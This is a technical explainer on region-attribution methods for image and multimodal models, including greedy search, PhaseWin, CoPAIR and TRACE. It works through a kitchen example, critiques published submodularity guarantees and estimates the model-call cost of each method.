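Redundancy becomes a bigger problem when the image is cut more finely. Suppose that any one of seven kettle superpixels raises the probability of "yes" by 0.70, that showing more of them adds nothing, and that the hob adds 0.20 whatever else is visible. The seven kettle superpixels share the 0.70, so each has a Shapley value of 0.10. The hob has a value of 0.20 and ranks first, although any one kettle superpixel would raise the probability far more on its own. If the kettle were a single superpixel, it would rank first with 0.70.

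The opposite problem arises when regions matter only in combination. Suppose the model recognises the kettle only if ten particular regions are all visible. A mask that keeps each region with probability one half will show all ten about once in 1,000 tries. Only about four of 4,000 random masks would reveal the effect, so it would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Gu and colleagues, who are promoting a rival search method, say that perturbation and Shapley methods achieve only moderate faithfulness because they are unstructured or approximate. Better sampling would address only part of this criticism, since the Shapley values in the three-region example were exact and still pointed to the wrong pair.

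A single score per region doesn't show which regions duplicate or complement each other. HSIC's pairwise scores recover some of this information, but the best set of eight regions may depend on how all eight work together. Testing every set of eight isn't practical, because an image with 64 regions has about 4.4 billion of them.

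## Searching for the regions that carry the answer

Instead of averaging over random masks, a search method looks directly for the few regions that are enough for the answer.

Most search methods add a set's sufficiency and necessity scores, where $f(S)$ is again the target score with only the regions in $S$ visible and $U$ is the set of all $n$ regions:

$$F(S) = f(S) + f(U) - f(U \setminus S)$$

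An analyst can look for the set of $k$ regions with the highest $F$, or for an order in which the leading regions score well at every length. For EAGLE, Chen and colleagues define the best order $\pi$ as the one that maximises a sum:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{r} F(\pi_{:r})$$

Here $\pi_{:r}$ is the set of the first $r$ regions in the order. Sixty-four regions have about $10^{89}$ possible orders, so no practical method can test them all.

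### Greedy search on five regions

Greedy search orders the regions one at a time. At each step it tries every region it hasn't yet chosen, adds the one that gives the highest $F$, and never changes an earlier choice.

Suppose the kitchen photograph has five regions: the kettle's spout, its handle, the hob, a row of mugs and a bare wall. The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers "yes" to the kettle question. The wall never affects the probability, and the spout and handle affect it only when both are visible, because neither looks like a kettle on its own.

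| Visible regions | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Mugs | 0.50 |
| Hob | 0.55 |
| Hob and mugs | 0.60 |
| Spout and handle | 0.90 |
| Spout and handle, with the hob, the mugs or both | 0.95 |

With only the hob visible, the probability is 0.55. Covering the hob leaves the full image's probability of 0.95 unchanged, so the hob's $F$ is 0.55 + 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.55. With only the spout visible, the probability is 0.10. Covering the spout lowers the full image's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, so the spout's $F$ is 0.10 + 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.45. The next table shows $F$ for every set that greedy search tries before only one region is left.

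| Region added | Step 1 | Step 2, after the hob | Step 3, after the spout | Step 4, after the mugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hob | 0.55 | | | |
| Spout | 0.45 | 1.00 | | |
| Mugs | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.45 | |
| Handle | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Wall | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.45 |

The spout and handle tie at step 2, and the search takes the spout. The final order is hob, spout, mugs, handle, wall. The search scores 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 sets. For $n$ regions it scores $n(n+1)/2$ sets, so the number of sets grows with the square of the number of regions.

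Greedy search's top two regions, the hob and the spout, have an $F$ of 1.00 and give a probability of only 0.55. The spout and handle together have an $F$ of 1.25 and give 0.90. Greedy search misses this pair because neither region scores well enough alone to come first. Its complete order isn't the best either, since the $F$ values along it add up to 6.60, while those for the order spout, handle, hob, mugs, wall add up to 6.70.

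The necessity score, which Visual Precision Search calls the collaboration score, is meant to find such pairs, whose regions contribute only in combination. It works when the pair is the only evidence. If the photograph had no hob or mugs, covering the spout alone would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, and greedy search would pick the spout and then the handle. In the full kitchen, the hob and mugs keep the probability at 0.60 when the spout is covered, so the score reflects much less of the spout's importance.

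Necessity can also favour a set that doesn't carry the answer. The hob, mugs and spout have the highest $F$ of any three regions, 1.45, because covering them removes the hob, the mugs and half the kettle. But they give a probability of only 0.60, while the spout, handle and hob give 0.95 with an $F$ of 1.40. An analyst who wants regions that are enough by themselves should search on sufficiency alone. Even then, greedy search would miss the pair of spout and handle, because it would take the hob and then the mugs, after which the spout, the handle and the wall would all appear equally useless.

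### From LIMA to EAGLE

In *Less Is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used greedy search to explain image classifiers and tested it on faces and bird species. Their version first needs a heatmap from another attribution method. It cuts the image into patches, ranks them by their heatmap values and groups patches with adjacent ranks into regions, so one region can include patches from different parts of the image. The search then scores sets of regions using a function with four parts.

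| Part | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Confidence | A network trained to estimate its own uncertainty is sure about the visible regions |
| Effectiveness | The chosen regions have different feature vectors |
| Consistency | The visible regions have features close to the target's |
| Collaboration | The remaining regions have features far from the target's |

Consistency and collaboration correspond to sufficiency and necessity, but they compare feature vectors instead of output probabilities. An outsider could therefore apply this version to a closed model only by taking the features from another network.

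*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and named it LIMA. LIMA replaces the heatmap with superpixels or SAM outlines, and its search fills the ranking from both ends. At each step, it places the best region at the front, uses the scores to shortlist weak regions, and places the weakest of these at the back. In the kitchen example, the wall would go to the back in the first step and drop out of later scans. LIMA runs 1.6 times faster than plain greedy search.

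Visual Precision Search and EAGLE drop the confidence and effectiveness parts, replace the feature comparisons with their own scores for boxes and tokens, and use plain greedy search.

They also share a way of turning the ranking into a heatmap. The top region gets a value of zero, and each later region gets the previous region's value minus the change in $F$ when it joined:

$$A_i = A_{i-1} - \big| F(\pi_{:i}) - F(\pi_{:i-1}) \big|$$

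With the greedy order, the kitchen's hob gets 0, the spout −0.45, the mugs −0.90, and the handle and the wall both −1.25. The handle and the wall share the lowest value on the map, even though the handle raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.95 and the wall doesn't change it. Chen and colleagues reason that a small change in $F$ means a region is about as important as the one before it. This reasoning fails when an irrelevant region follows an important one, so the ranking is more reliable than the map's colours.

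### The appeal to diminishing returns

Greedy search has a well-known guarantee for functions that are monotone and submodular. A monotone function never falls when a region joins the set. A submodular function has diminishing returns, which means that a region $i$ adds at least as much to a set $A$ as to any larger set $B$ that contains $A$:

$$F(A \cup \{i\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{i\}) - F(B)$$

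If the empty set also scores zero, a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser and colleagues guarantees that the greedy set of $k$ regions scores at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the score of the best set of that size.

*Less Is More* (2024) and Visual Precision Search both claim this guarantee. Their results assume that each added region "is contributing to model interpretation", a condition that the theorem statements don't define. The condition matters because parts of these scores can fall when a region is added. For example, the effectiveness score adds up the distance from each region's feature vector to its nearest neighbour. Two regions at a distance of 1 from each other score 2, but adding a third with the same features as one of them lowers the total to 1. Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's confidence can be higher on a few regions than on the whole image, so revealing the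 remaining regions must lower it at some point.

In EAGLE, Chen and colleagues are more careful. They say that the score isn't strictly submodular for multimodal models and appeal to weak submodularity, a relaxed form of diminishing returns. The submodularity ratio $\gamma$ measures how far the score departs from the strict form:

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S} \; \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \big( F(L \cup \{i\}) - F(L) \big)}{F(L \cup S) - F(L)}$$

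Here $L$ is a starting set and $S$ is a set of regions outside it. The numerator sums the gains in score from adding each region in $S$ to $L$ separately, and the denominator is the gain from adding them all together. If $\gamma$ is 1, the score is submodular. Otherwise, the guarantee for greedy search weakens from $1 - 1/e$ to $1 - e^{-\gamma}$.

In the kitchen, the spout and handle each add 0.35 to the empty set but add 1.15 together, a ratio of 0.70/1.15 = 0.61. The ratio is lowest when starting with the spout and handle. The hob and mugs then add 0.15 and 0.10 separately but 0.55 together, so $\gamma$ is 0.25/0.55 = 0.45. The guarantee would be about 37% of the best score. Greedy search does much better for sets of two, getting 0.90 of the 1.15 available above the empty set, or 78%.

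Chen and colleagues give no value for $\gamma$ in their bound, and computing it exactly would be impractical because it is the minimum of a ratio over every pair of non-overlapping sets of regions. With 64 regions, there are about $3 \times 10^{30}$ such pairs. Testing a sample of pairs gives only an upper limit on $\gamma$, since an untested pair may have a lower ratio, so experiments can't establish that the guarantee is strong, though they could show that it is weak. The bound also requires a monotone score, but Chen and colleagues note that a token's probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears.

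### Why the combined score can't be submodular

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, prove that $F$ can't be submodular unless it is additive, which means that each region always adds the same amount, whatever else is visible. The proof starts by adding the score of a set $X$ to the score of its complement, the set of all other regions:

$$F(X) + F(U \setminus X) = \big[f(X) + f(U) - f(U \setminus X)\big] + \big[f(U \setminus X) + f(U) - f(X)\big] = 2f(U)$$

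So $F(X) = C - F(U \setminus X)$, where $C = 2f(U)$ is a constant. Submodularity has an equivalent definition, which must hold for any two sets $A$ and $B$:

$$F(A) + F(B) \ge F(A \cup B) + F(A \cap B)$$

If this holds for all sets, it also holds for the complements of $A$ and $B$. The union of those complements is the complement of $A \cap B$, and their intersection is the complement of $A \cup B$. Replacing the score of each complement with $C$ minus the score of the original set gives:

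$$2C - F(A) - F(B) \ge 2C - F(A \cap B) - F(A \cup B)$$

Cancelling $2C$ and changing the signs gives $F(A) + F(B) \le F(A \cup B) + F(A \cap B)$. This inequality defines a supermodular function, which has increasing returns. A submodular $F$ would therefore also be supermodular, which is only possible if every region adds a fixed amount. An analyst could then score each region once and sort the results instead of searching.

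The same identity implies that a region adds as much when it joins first as when it joins last. The handle, for example, adds 0.35 in both positions. If its contribution never grew as more regions were added, it would have to add exactly 0.35 in every position in between, but it adds 0.80 right after the spout.

The proof applies directly to Visual Precision Search and EAGLE, whose scores have the same form as $F$ apart from a constant. Limiting the claim to regions that "contribute" doesn't make it true, because any region with diminishing returns in all contexts would have to add the same amount in each. The proof doesn't apply directly to the four-part score from *Less Is More*, because its confidence and effectiveness parts don't have this symmetry.

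Hua Zhang and Xiaochun Cao co-wrote *PhaseWin* as well as *Less Is More*, Visual Precision Search and EAGLE, so the correction comes from some of the same researchers. The older claim still appears in *A Good Initialization*, where Gu and colleagues credit greedy search with "a provably high-quality ordering".

Greedy search can work well without the guarantee. In *PhaseWin*, Gu and colleagues argue that this is because insertion AUC rewards early rises in the target score, and greedy search always takes the largest immediate gain. They also describe a test based on the fact that the gains in a greedy search never grow from one step to the next if the function is monotone and submodular. On one sample image, the curve for Grounding DINO mostly flattens, though some gains grow, while the curve for Florence-2 bends upwards, which suggests that its regions help each other. The test can rule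 out submodularity but can't confirm it. In the kitchen, the greedy gains never grow (they are 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.35 and 0), but the score isn't submodular.

### PhaseWin

Plain greedy search rescores every remaining region after each choice, including regions that have looked useless from the start. PhaseWin avoids most of this work by dividing the search into phases:

1. Scan all the remaining regions and add the one with the largest gain to the ranking. This region is the anchor.
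2. Compare the other gains with the anchor's. Shortlist the regions above an upper threshold, discard those at or below a lower one, and keep the rest for the next phase.
3. Sort the shortlist by gain and place the top regions in a window, which holds 16 when the image has 50 or 64 regions. Rescore one or more of them, since the chosen set has grown since the scan.
4. If a new gain is too small compared with that of the last accepted region, end the phase. Otherwise accept the region, or defer it so that the search can try others first. Refill the window from the shortlist and continue.
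5. Start the next phase with a new scan.

In the kitchen, the first scan gives gains of 0.45 for the hob, 0.40 for the mugs, 0.35 each for the spout and the handle, and 0 for the wall. The hob becomes the anchor. Suppose that regions with at least 70% of its gain make the shortlist and those below 5% are dropped. The mugs, spout and handle are then shortlisted, and the wall is dropped. The mugs come first in the window, but rescoring cuts their gain to 0.10 because the hob already provides most of what they add. If a phase ends when a gain falls below half the last accepted one, this phase ends here. The next scan picks the spout, as greedy search did. With a looser stopping rule, PhaseWin could accept the mugs second and depart from the greedy order.

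PhaseWin approximates greedy search with less computation, so it misses the spout and handle as a pair too. Its lower threshold may also discard a region that is useless at first but valuable later, which is why Gu and colleagues set this threshold very low.

With a fixed window size, the number of scores computed in one phase is proportional to $n$, because the scan scores each remaining region once and the window adds a limited number of further scores per region. The total across all phases is therefore also proportional to $n$, as long as the number of phases doesn't grow when the analyst cuts the image more finely.

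To limit the number of phases, Gu and colleagues assume that the regions fall into $q$ blocks, each representing one piece of evidence:

$$F(X) = \Phi(B(X)) + R(X)$$

$B(X)$ is the set of blocks with at least one region in $X$, and $\Phi$ is a monotone, submodular function of those blocks. $R$ is a small remainder, to which each region adds at most $\varepsilon$. The first region from a block therefore adds nearly all of the block's value, and later ones add little. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the least that any new block can add, every anchor comes from a new block while any remain. The search then has at most $q$ such phases, plus a last one for the remaining regions, and the total computation is proportional to $(q+1)n$. A photograph with four pieces of evidence would need at most five phases, whether it had 64 regions or 256.

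### What survives of PhaseWin's guarantee

Under the block assumption, Gu and colleagues also prove a version of the greedy guarantee. If $S_k$ is the set of PhaseWin's first $k$ regions and $S_k^*$ is the best set of at most $k$, then:

$$F(S_k) \ge C_k \big( F(S_k^*) - k\varepsilon \big), \qquad C_k = \frac{1 - \left(1 - \frac{\kappa(1 + k\rho)}{k}\right)^k}{1 + k\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the lower threshold as a share of the anchor's gain, and $\kappa$ is the smallest share of the best available gain that PhaseWin accepts. When $\kappa$ is close to 1 and $\rho$ is tiny, $C_k$ approaches the familiar 63%. With $k = 8$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.01$, $C_k$ is about 40%.

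However, this block structure conflicts with the paper's own proof about $F$. Suppose a block contains two regions. Adding one of them to the empty set activates the block and raises $F$ by at least the smallest block gain. Adding the same region last raises $F$ by at most $\varepsilon$, because the other region has already activated the block. The identity $F(X) = C - F(U \setminus X)$ requires these two gains to be equal, but the cost theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than every block gain. Both can hold only if every block has a single region. Then $q$ equals $n$, and the cost limit grows with the square of $n$, as it does for greedy search.

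The theorem therefore can't explain why the number of evaluations PhaseWin needs would grow only linearly when it searches on the combined score, which Gu and colleagues use in their experiments. PhaseWin may still save many evaluations in practice. The argument can hold for a search on sufficiency alone, an option the paper mentions, because the conflict comes from adding the necessity score.

Even then, the block assumption excludes pairs like the spout and handle. If they were in the same block, either one alone would provide nearly all of the block's value. If they were in different blocks, adding the spout first couldn't make the handle add much more. So the guarantee doesn't cover the kind of image where greedy search is most likely to fail.

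The proof needs two more conditions. PhaseWin mustn't discard all the regions of a block before choosing one of them, and the combined score has to track the target score:

$$\lambda_1 f(X) + b_1 \le F(X) \le \lambda_2 f(X) + b_2$$

The second condition is needed to turn a result about $F$ into one about the model's probability. Some constants always satisfy it, since $\lambda_1$ can be zero, but loose constants make the guarantee worthless. Gu and colleagues give an extreme case where showing any set of regions produces the same target score as showing the remaining regions. $F$ is then the same for every set, so it cannot guide the search.

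### CoPAIR

In *A Good Initialization*, Gu and colleagues try to improve the start of the search. They observe that PhaseWin falls furthest behind greedy search when the cutting of the image scatters one piece of evidence over several small regions. None of the fragments stands out in the early scans. Their first remedy, CoPAIR, tests larger groups of regions before it turns to single ones:

1. Cluster neighbouring regions into about $2\sqrt{n}$ groups, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 32. An image with 64 regions gets 16 groups.
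2. Score each group alone and keep the best ones. With 16 groups, the published settings keep 14.
3. Score every pair of these groups, which makes 91 pairs.
4. Take the best pair, unless it beats the best single group by less than 0.05 and that group scores at least 0.1 alone. If the choice still scores below 0.1, add a third group.
5. Rank the small regions inside the chosen groups by greedy search. Keep the shortest run of them that reaches 80% of the groups' score, and release the rest.

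Greedy search or PhaseWin then starts from these regions and ranks all the others.

CoPAIR can find the spout and handle even when they lie in different groups, because it tests the groups together. With 64 regions, it discards hardly any groups before the pairing step, so a group that is useless alone still has a good chance of being tested with the one it needs. With 256 regions there are 32 groups, and CoPAIR still keeps only 14, so it is more likely to discard part of such a pair before testing the two together.

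A group also contains whatever lies next to the evidence, such as a piece of wall behind the handle. Gu and colleagues therefore use CoPAIR to start a ranking, not to find the smallest set of regions behind an answer.

### TRACE

TRACE searches for a set of exactly $k$ small regions instead of ranking them all. It uses the cross-entropy method, which draws random candidate sets, keeps the best ones and makes similar sets more likely in the next round. Gu and colleagues choose from 64 regions, setting $k$ to 8 for image classifiers and 10 for yes/no questions to multimodal models.

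1. Give every region the same weight.
2. Draw 32 masks. Each contains $k$ different regions, and a region with a higher weight is more likely to be among them.
3. Score each mask and keep the best seven, about a fifth of the 32.
4. Raise the weights of regions that appear often in these seven masks and lower the weights of the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds, then return the best mask from any round.

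TRACE draws 160 masks in total and reuses the stored score if it draws the same mask twice. An analyst who needs a full ranking can pass the mask to greedy search or PhaseWin, using the same 80% rule as CoPAIR.

The weight of region $i$ is $e^{\theta_i}$, where $\theta_i$ starts at zero. If the region appears in a share $\hat p_i$ of the best seven masks, the update is:

$$\tilde p_i = 0.95\,\hat p_i + 0.05\,\frac{k}{n}, \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow 0.3\,\theta_i + 0.7 \log \frac{\tilde p_i}{1 - \tilde p_i}$$

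The small term $0.05\,k/n$ stops any region's chance from falling to zero, but the weights still change fast. With 64 regions and $k = 8$, a region that appears in five of the seven masks ends the first round with about 60 times the weight of a region that appears in none. If the seven masks were purely random, about 25 of the 64 regions would appear in none of them. TRACE can therefore lower the weight of a useful region early on, although the region can recover if it appears in good masks later.

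Unlike greedy search, TRACE doesn't require a region to be useful on its own. Suppose the spout and handle are two of 64 regions. A random mask of eight regions contains both about 1.4% of the time, so there is a 36% chance that at least one of the first 32 masks includes the pair. Even if the weights never changed, the chance would rise to 89% over 160 masks. For three regions that work only together, the chance for 160 masks is 19%.

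In their main experiments, Gu and colleagues score masks by sufficiency alone. This fits the aim of finding regions that carry the answer, and it avoids the preference for sets like the hob, mugs and spout. It also means the regions TRACE returns may not be necessary, since the model might answer the same way without them. The analyst also has to choose $k$ in advance. If the answer depends on three regions and $k$ is 8, TRACE will also return five regions that may have little effect.

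### How likely TRACE is to find a good mask

Gu and colleagues don't claim that TRACE finds the best possible mask. Instead, they calculate the chance that at least one of its masks scores 80% of the best or more. If a single mask drawn in round $r$ does so with probability $p_r$, all 32 masks in that round miss with probability $(1 - p_r)^{32}$, and the chance of at least one success over five rounds is:

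$$P = 1 - \prod_{r=0}^{4} (1 - p_r)^{32}$$

This calculation doesn't rely on diminishing returns, so the proof about the combined score doesn't affect it. The result depends on $p_r$, and Gu and colleagues assume several values for it. They also compare a search that never improves with one in which each round multiplies the odds of drawing a good mask by 1.5.

| Chance that one mask is good enough at the start | Success without improvement | Success if the odds grow by 1.5 each round |
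|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 27.4% | 56.9% |
| 0.5% | 55.2% | 87.8% |
| 1% | 80.0% | 98.5% |
| 2% | 96.1% | 99.98% |

They call 87.8% a conservative estimate because it assumes a starting chance of only 0.5%, with odds that grow by a factor of 1.5. But neither number was measured, and the odds may not grow at all. In the kitchen with 64 regions, there is a 64% chance that no mask in the first round contains both the spout and the handle. The best seven masks will then mostly contain the hob or the mugs, and the update will give those regions more weight. The spout and handle will gain or lose weight by chance, so the second round may be less likely to find them than the first.

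A more detailed version of the bound uses PhaseWin's blocks but requires only that activating more blocks never lowers $\Phi$, so the spout and handle can be two blocks that are valuable only together. Success becomes much less likely as the number of necessary blocks grows. For example, if the necessary blocks equally share 10% of the total weight at the start and their odds grow by 1.5 each round, the estimated chance of success is 98.9% for two blocks and 43.0% for three.

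Researchers could measure the missing quantities on smaller problems. An image with 16 regions has only 1,820 four-region masks, so they could score every mask, find the best one, and count how often TRACE's draws come close to it in each round.

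## What each method costs in model calls

Scoring every four-region mask of a 16-region image takes 1,820 model calls. Greedy search takes more than twice as many to rank the regions of a 64-region image. The table gives the number of model calls needed to explain one answer about a 64-region image, assuming that each call returns an exact target score after one forward pass, as forced scoring does.

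| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Rounds that must run one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one region at a time | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| TRACE, mask only | 160 | 0 | 5 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | 2,048 | 0 | 1 |
| PhaseWin | 1,540 to 2,240 | 0 | Dozens |
| Greedy search | 4,160 | 0 | 64 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
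| Integrated Gradients | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 1 per noisy copy | 1 per noisy copy | 1 |
| IGOS++ | At least 2 per adjustment | At least 2 per adjustment | 1 per adjustment |

The figures for LIME, HSIC, KernelSHAP and RISE are common budgets, and an analyst can choose others. *PhaseWin*, by Gu and colleagues, uses these budgets for RISE and HSIC. The PhaseWin range covers two multimodal models answering yes/no questions. Only the figures for greedy search and for hiding one region at a time follow directly from the number of regions.

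### Where greedy search's 4,160 calls come from

With 64 regions, greedy search scores 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 candidate sets. The combined score needs two model runs for each candidate, one with only its regions visible and one with them hidden. The total for $n$ regions is therefore:

$$2 \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2} = n(n+1)$$

With 64 regions, this gives 4,160 calls. In the EAGLE paper, Chen and colleagues report $n(n+1)/2$ "inferences", but that is the number of candidates, and the number of model runs is twice as large.

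Measured counts agree with the formula. In *A Good Initialization*, Gu and colleagues report an average of 4,148 calls for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 4,255 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects in photographs. Small differences like these are expected because superpixel software treats the requested number of regions as a target. In *PhaseWin*, greedy search on one detection benchmark averages 2,549 calls with 50 regions, where the formula gives 2,550. With 100 regions it averages 10,100, which matches the formula exactly.

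Two call counts in *PhaseWin* don't match the stated number of regions. The image classification tests are also set to 50 regions, but greedy search takes only about 1,740 calls, which corresponds to about 41 regions. For captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it takes 2,932 calls, which corresponds to about 54 regions, although the paper's general setting for captions is 64. The software may have returned fewer regions than requested, or the 7B test may have used a different setting. Either way, these counts don't show how many calls greedy search needs for 50 or 64 regions.

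Whether greedy search needs more model calls than random masks, as it is reputed to, depends on the number of regions. RISE with 5,000 masks needs more calls than greedy search until the image has about 70 regions.

### What a cheaper search leaves out

On the same POPE questions, PhaseWin took 2,239 calls for Qwen and 1,543 for LLaVA. Based on the speed-up Chen and colleagues report, LIMA would take about 2,600 calls at 64 regions if model calls account for all the running time.

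TRACE draws at most 160 masks, and Gu and colleagues measured 164 calls, perhaps because a few reference runs are included. This is about 25 times fewer than greedy search, but the two methods do different jobs. Greedy search ranks all 64 regions using sufficiency and necessity, while TRACE picks ten regions using sufficiency alone. A greedy search that also used sufficiency alone and stopped after ten regions would need:

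$$64 + 63 + \dots + 55 = 595$$

TRACE would then be less than four times cheaper. If TRACE scored necessity as well, it would need up to 320 calls.

Most of the saving disappears when the analyst wants a full ranking. Starting greedy search from a TRACE mask took 3,984 calls on POPE with Qwen, 4% fewer than greedy search alone. Judging by the call count, about three of the mask's ten regions remain after the 80% rule is applied, so greedy search still has to rank the other 61.

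CoPAIR needs about as many model calls as TRACE to produce a mask. It uses 107 calls for its 16 single groups and 91 pairs, and another 36 to order the eight or so regions in a pair. The total of 143 is close to the average of 142 measured on RePOPE.

Beyond a certain point, more model calls barely improve TRACE's results. In a test on 100 images with an image classifier, Gu and colleagues varied the number of masks and let greedy search complete each ranking. With 40 masks, the insertion score was 0.841, hardly better than the 0.839 of greedy search alone. The score rose to 0.872 with 160 masks, but increasing the number to 320 added less than 0.002.

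### Using fewer regions

An analyst can also save calls by dividing the image into fewer regions. Greedy search takes 1,332 calls with 36 regions, about a third as many as with 64.

Chen and colleagues tested this on captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. EAGLE's insertion score was 0.687 with 36 regions and 0.701 with 64, while deletion was 0.459 and 0.460. Two thirds of the calls at 64 regions therefore added only 0.014 to the insertion score and didn't improve deletion. Coarse regions do make the map less detailed, since a region that contains both the kettle and part of the hob can't show which of them mattered.

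PhaseWin should have its largest advantage on finely cut images, because its theory predicts that calls grow in proportion to the number of regions. The abstract of *PhaseWin* says that the experiments confirm this. But the results for Grounding DINO show the opposite pattern:

| Benchmark | Greedy, 50 regions | Greedy, 100 regions | PhaseWin, 50 regions | PhaseWin, 100 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
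| MS COCO | 2,549 | 10,100 | 537 | 2,853 |
| RefCOCO | 2,291 | 10,100 | 630 | 3,383 |
| LVIS, rare objects | 2,545 | 10,100 | 466 | 2,727 |

When the number of regions doubles, PhaseWin's calls increase more than fivefold and greedy search's about fourfold. On MS COCO, greedy search makes 4.7 times as many calls as PhaseWin with 50 regions, but only 3.5 times as many with 100. The published counts don't show linear growth, but they aren't a clean test of the theory, because Gu and colleagues also doubled the window size and changed the stopping threshold for 100 regions. With fixed settings, the growth might be slower.

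Coarse greedy search also looks like a reasonable alternative. On MS COCO, greedy search with 50 regions had an insertion score of 0.520 and used 2,549 calls, while PhaseWin with 100 regions scored 0.514 and used 2,853. The result was similar on LVIS. On RefCOCO, PhaseWin with 100 regions did slightly better but used 48% more calls. Insertion scores for different region sizes are only roughly comparable, so small differences mean little.

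### Why calls cost different amounts

Forced scoring takes one forward pass even for a long answer, but writing an answer takes one step per token. In round numbers, a model with seven billion parameters does about 14 billion operations per token, so an image and question of 1,000 tokens take 14 trillion. A graphics processor (GPU) that does 100 trillion operations a second processes them in 0.14 seconds. Each later step processes only one new token, but the GPU still has to read all the weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 14 GB, and reading them at a terabyte per second takes 0.014 seconds. Writing forty tokens therefore takes about 0.7 seconds, while scoring forty known tokens takes about 0.15. Processing several requests together narrows the gap, because the GPU can read the weights once for all of them at each step.

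Those later steps are fast because the model keeps its internal values for earlier tokens. With prompt caching, the service can also reuse these values across requests that begin with the same tokens, and it may charge less for the shared tokens.

Masking prevents most of this reuse. In a standard language model, the values at each position depend on everything before it, so changing an image token invalidates the values for all later tokens. Even a small mask in the bottom right corner of an image can change the first image token, because vision encoders usually let every patch exchange information with every other patch. Only the text before the image stays reusable. Moving the question before the image would lengthen this part only slightly, and it may change the answer.

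Caching works better when an analyst sends the same masked image several times, either to ask different questions about it or to estimate a probability by counting answers, because all or nearly all of the input stays the same.

### Running calls in parallel

Searches can run only some of their model calls in parallel, whereas random masks can all be scored at once. TRACE needs the results from each batch of 32 masks before it draws the next 32. Greedy search can score all the candidates within a step together, but it must run its 64 steps in order.

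If each call takes two seconds and the service handles 100 at once, TRACE takes 10 seconds and RISE, with its 5,000 masks, takes 100. Greedy search makes fewer calls than RISE but takes 156 seconds, because its early steps need two batches each and its later steps leave most of the capacity idle.

PhaseWin saves less time than its call count suggests. One of its window policies rescores a single region before deciding whether to accept it, so a full ranking still takes dozens of rounds. If the service can run all the candidates in a greedy step at once, PhaseWin may be no faster than greedy search. It helps most when calls run one at a time or when the analyst pays for each call.

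Services also limit how many tokens a customer can send per minute. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens per call, an analyst can make 200 calls a minute. RISE then takes 25 minutes, greedy search about 21 and TRACE less than one. The limit removes most of the benefit of making calls in parallel, so waiting time again depends mainly on the number of calls.

Discounts for slow processing favour random masks even more. Suppose a service halves its price for batches that may take up to a day. RISE needs one batch, TRACE needs five in succession, and greedy search needs 64 in succession, which could take two months.

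### From calls to money

If we assume, for illustration, a price of $4 per million input tokens and 1,000 tokens for the masked image and question, each call costs $0.004, ignoring the one-word answer. The last column of the table gives the cost when the service returns only text and the analyst has to estimate probabilities by counting answers. For methods that compare individual masks, it uses 25 repeats, which gives a standard error of 0.1 when the probability is near one half.

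| Method | Calls with exact scores | Cost with exact scores | Cost with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one region at a time | 65 | $0.26 | $6.50 |
| TRACE, mask only | 160 | $0.64 | $16 |
| LIME | 1,000 | $4 | $4 |
| PhaseWin, Qwen on POPE | 2,240 | $8.96 | $224 |
| Greedy search | 4,160 | $16.64 | $416 |
| RISE | 5,000 | $20 | $20 |

LIME and RISE can work with a single yes or no per mask, so text-only access changes how the methods rank by number of model calls. RISE needs more calls than greedy search when exact scores are available, but about a twentieth as many when they aren't.

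TRACE is harder to use without repeated calls. With only one call per mask, every score would be 0 or 1, so if 15 of the 32 masks in a round produced "yes", choosing the best seven among them would be arbitrary. An analyst should also score the final mask again with fresh calls, because luck inflates the winning score.

Caching can reduce the cost of repeated requests. If the service charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has already processed, 25 identical requests cost as much as 3.4 ordinary ones. Greedy search would then cost about $57 with text-only access, and TRACE about $2.20. These savings are possible only if the service caches inputs as short as 1,000 tokens, which it may not do.

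Reasoning raises the cost. Suppose the model writes 500 reasoning tokens before each answer and output costs $20 per million tokens. That adds $0.01 to each call, two and a half times the price of the input. Greedy search with 25 repeats would then cost $1,456 at full input prices, and TRACE would cost $56. Input caching doesn't reduce the cost of reasoning, since the model writes new reasoning for every call.

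One greedy search with exact scores would cost about $500 for an image at GPT-5.6's limit of 30,000 patches, if the service charged one token per patch. An analyst can shrink the image first to reduce the cost, but the explanation then applies to the model's answer about the smaller image.

These figures are for one answer. Gu and colleagues test their Qwen model on 270 wrong answers from RePOPE. At $0.004 per call, a study of that size would cost about $4,500 with greedy search and $173 with TRACE. A company investigating a single serious error could easily afford either method, but a researcher comparing several methods on several closed models might not be able to.

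Checking the result takes extra model calls, which neither paper includes in its call counts. Drawing separate insertion and deletion curves for 64 regions takes about 130 calls, nearly as many as TRACE's whole search. Greedy search on the combined score already produces the points on both curves, so the analyst can reuse them if the evaluation uses the same baseline and target. A TRACE mask needs only two more measurements if the analyst only wants to know what happens when its regions are kept or removed.

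### Gradients on owned hardware

Someone who runs an open model pays for memory and time instead of calls. A forward pass can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs those values again, so the software normally stores them for every layer until the calculation is finished.

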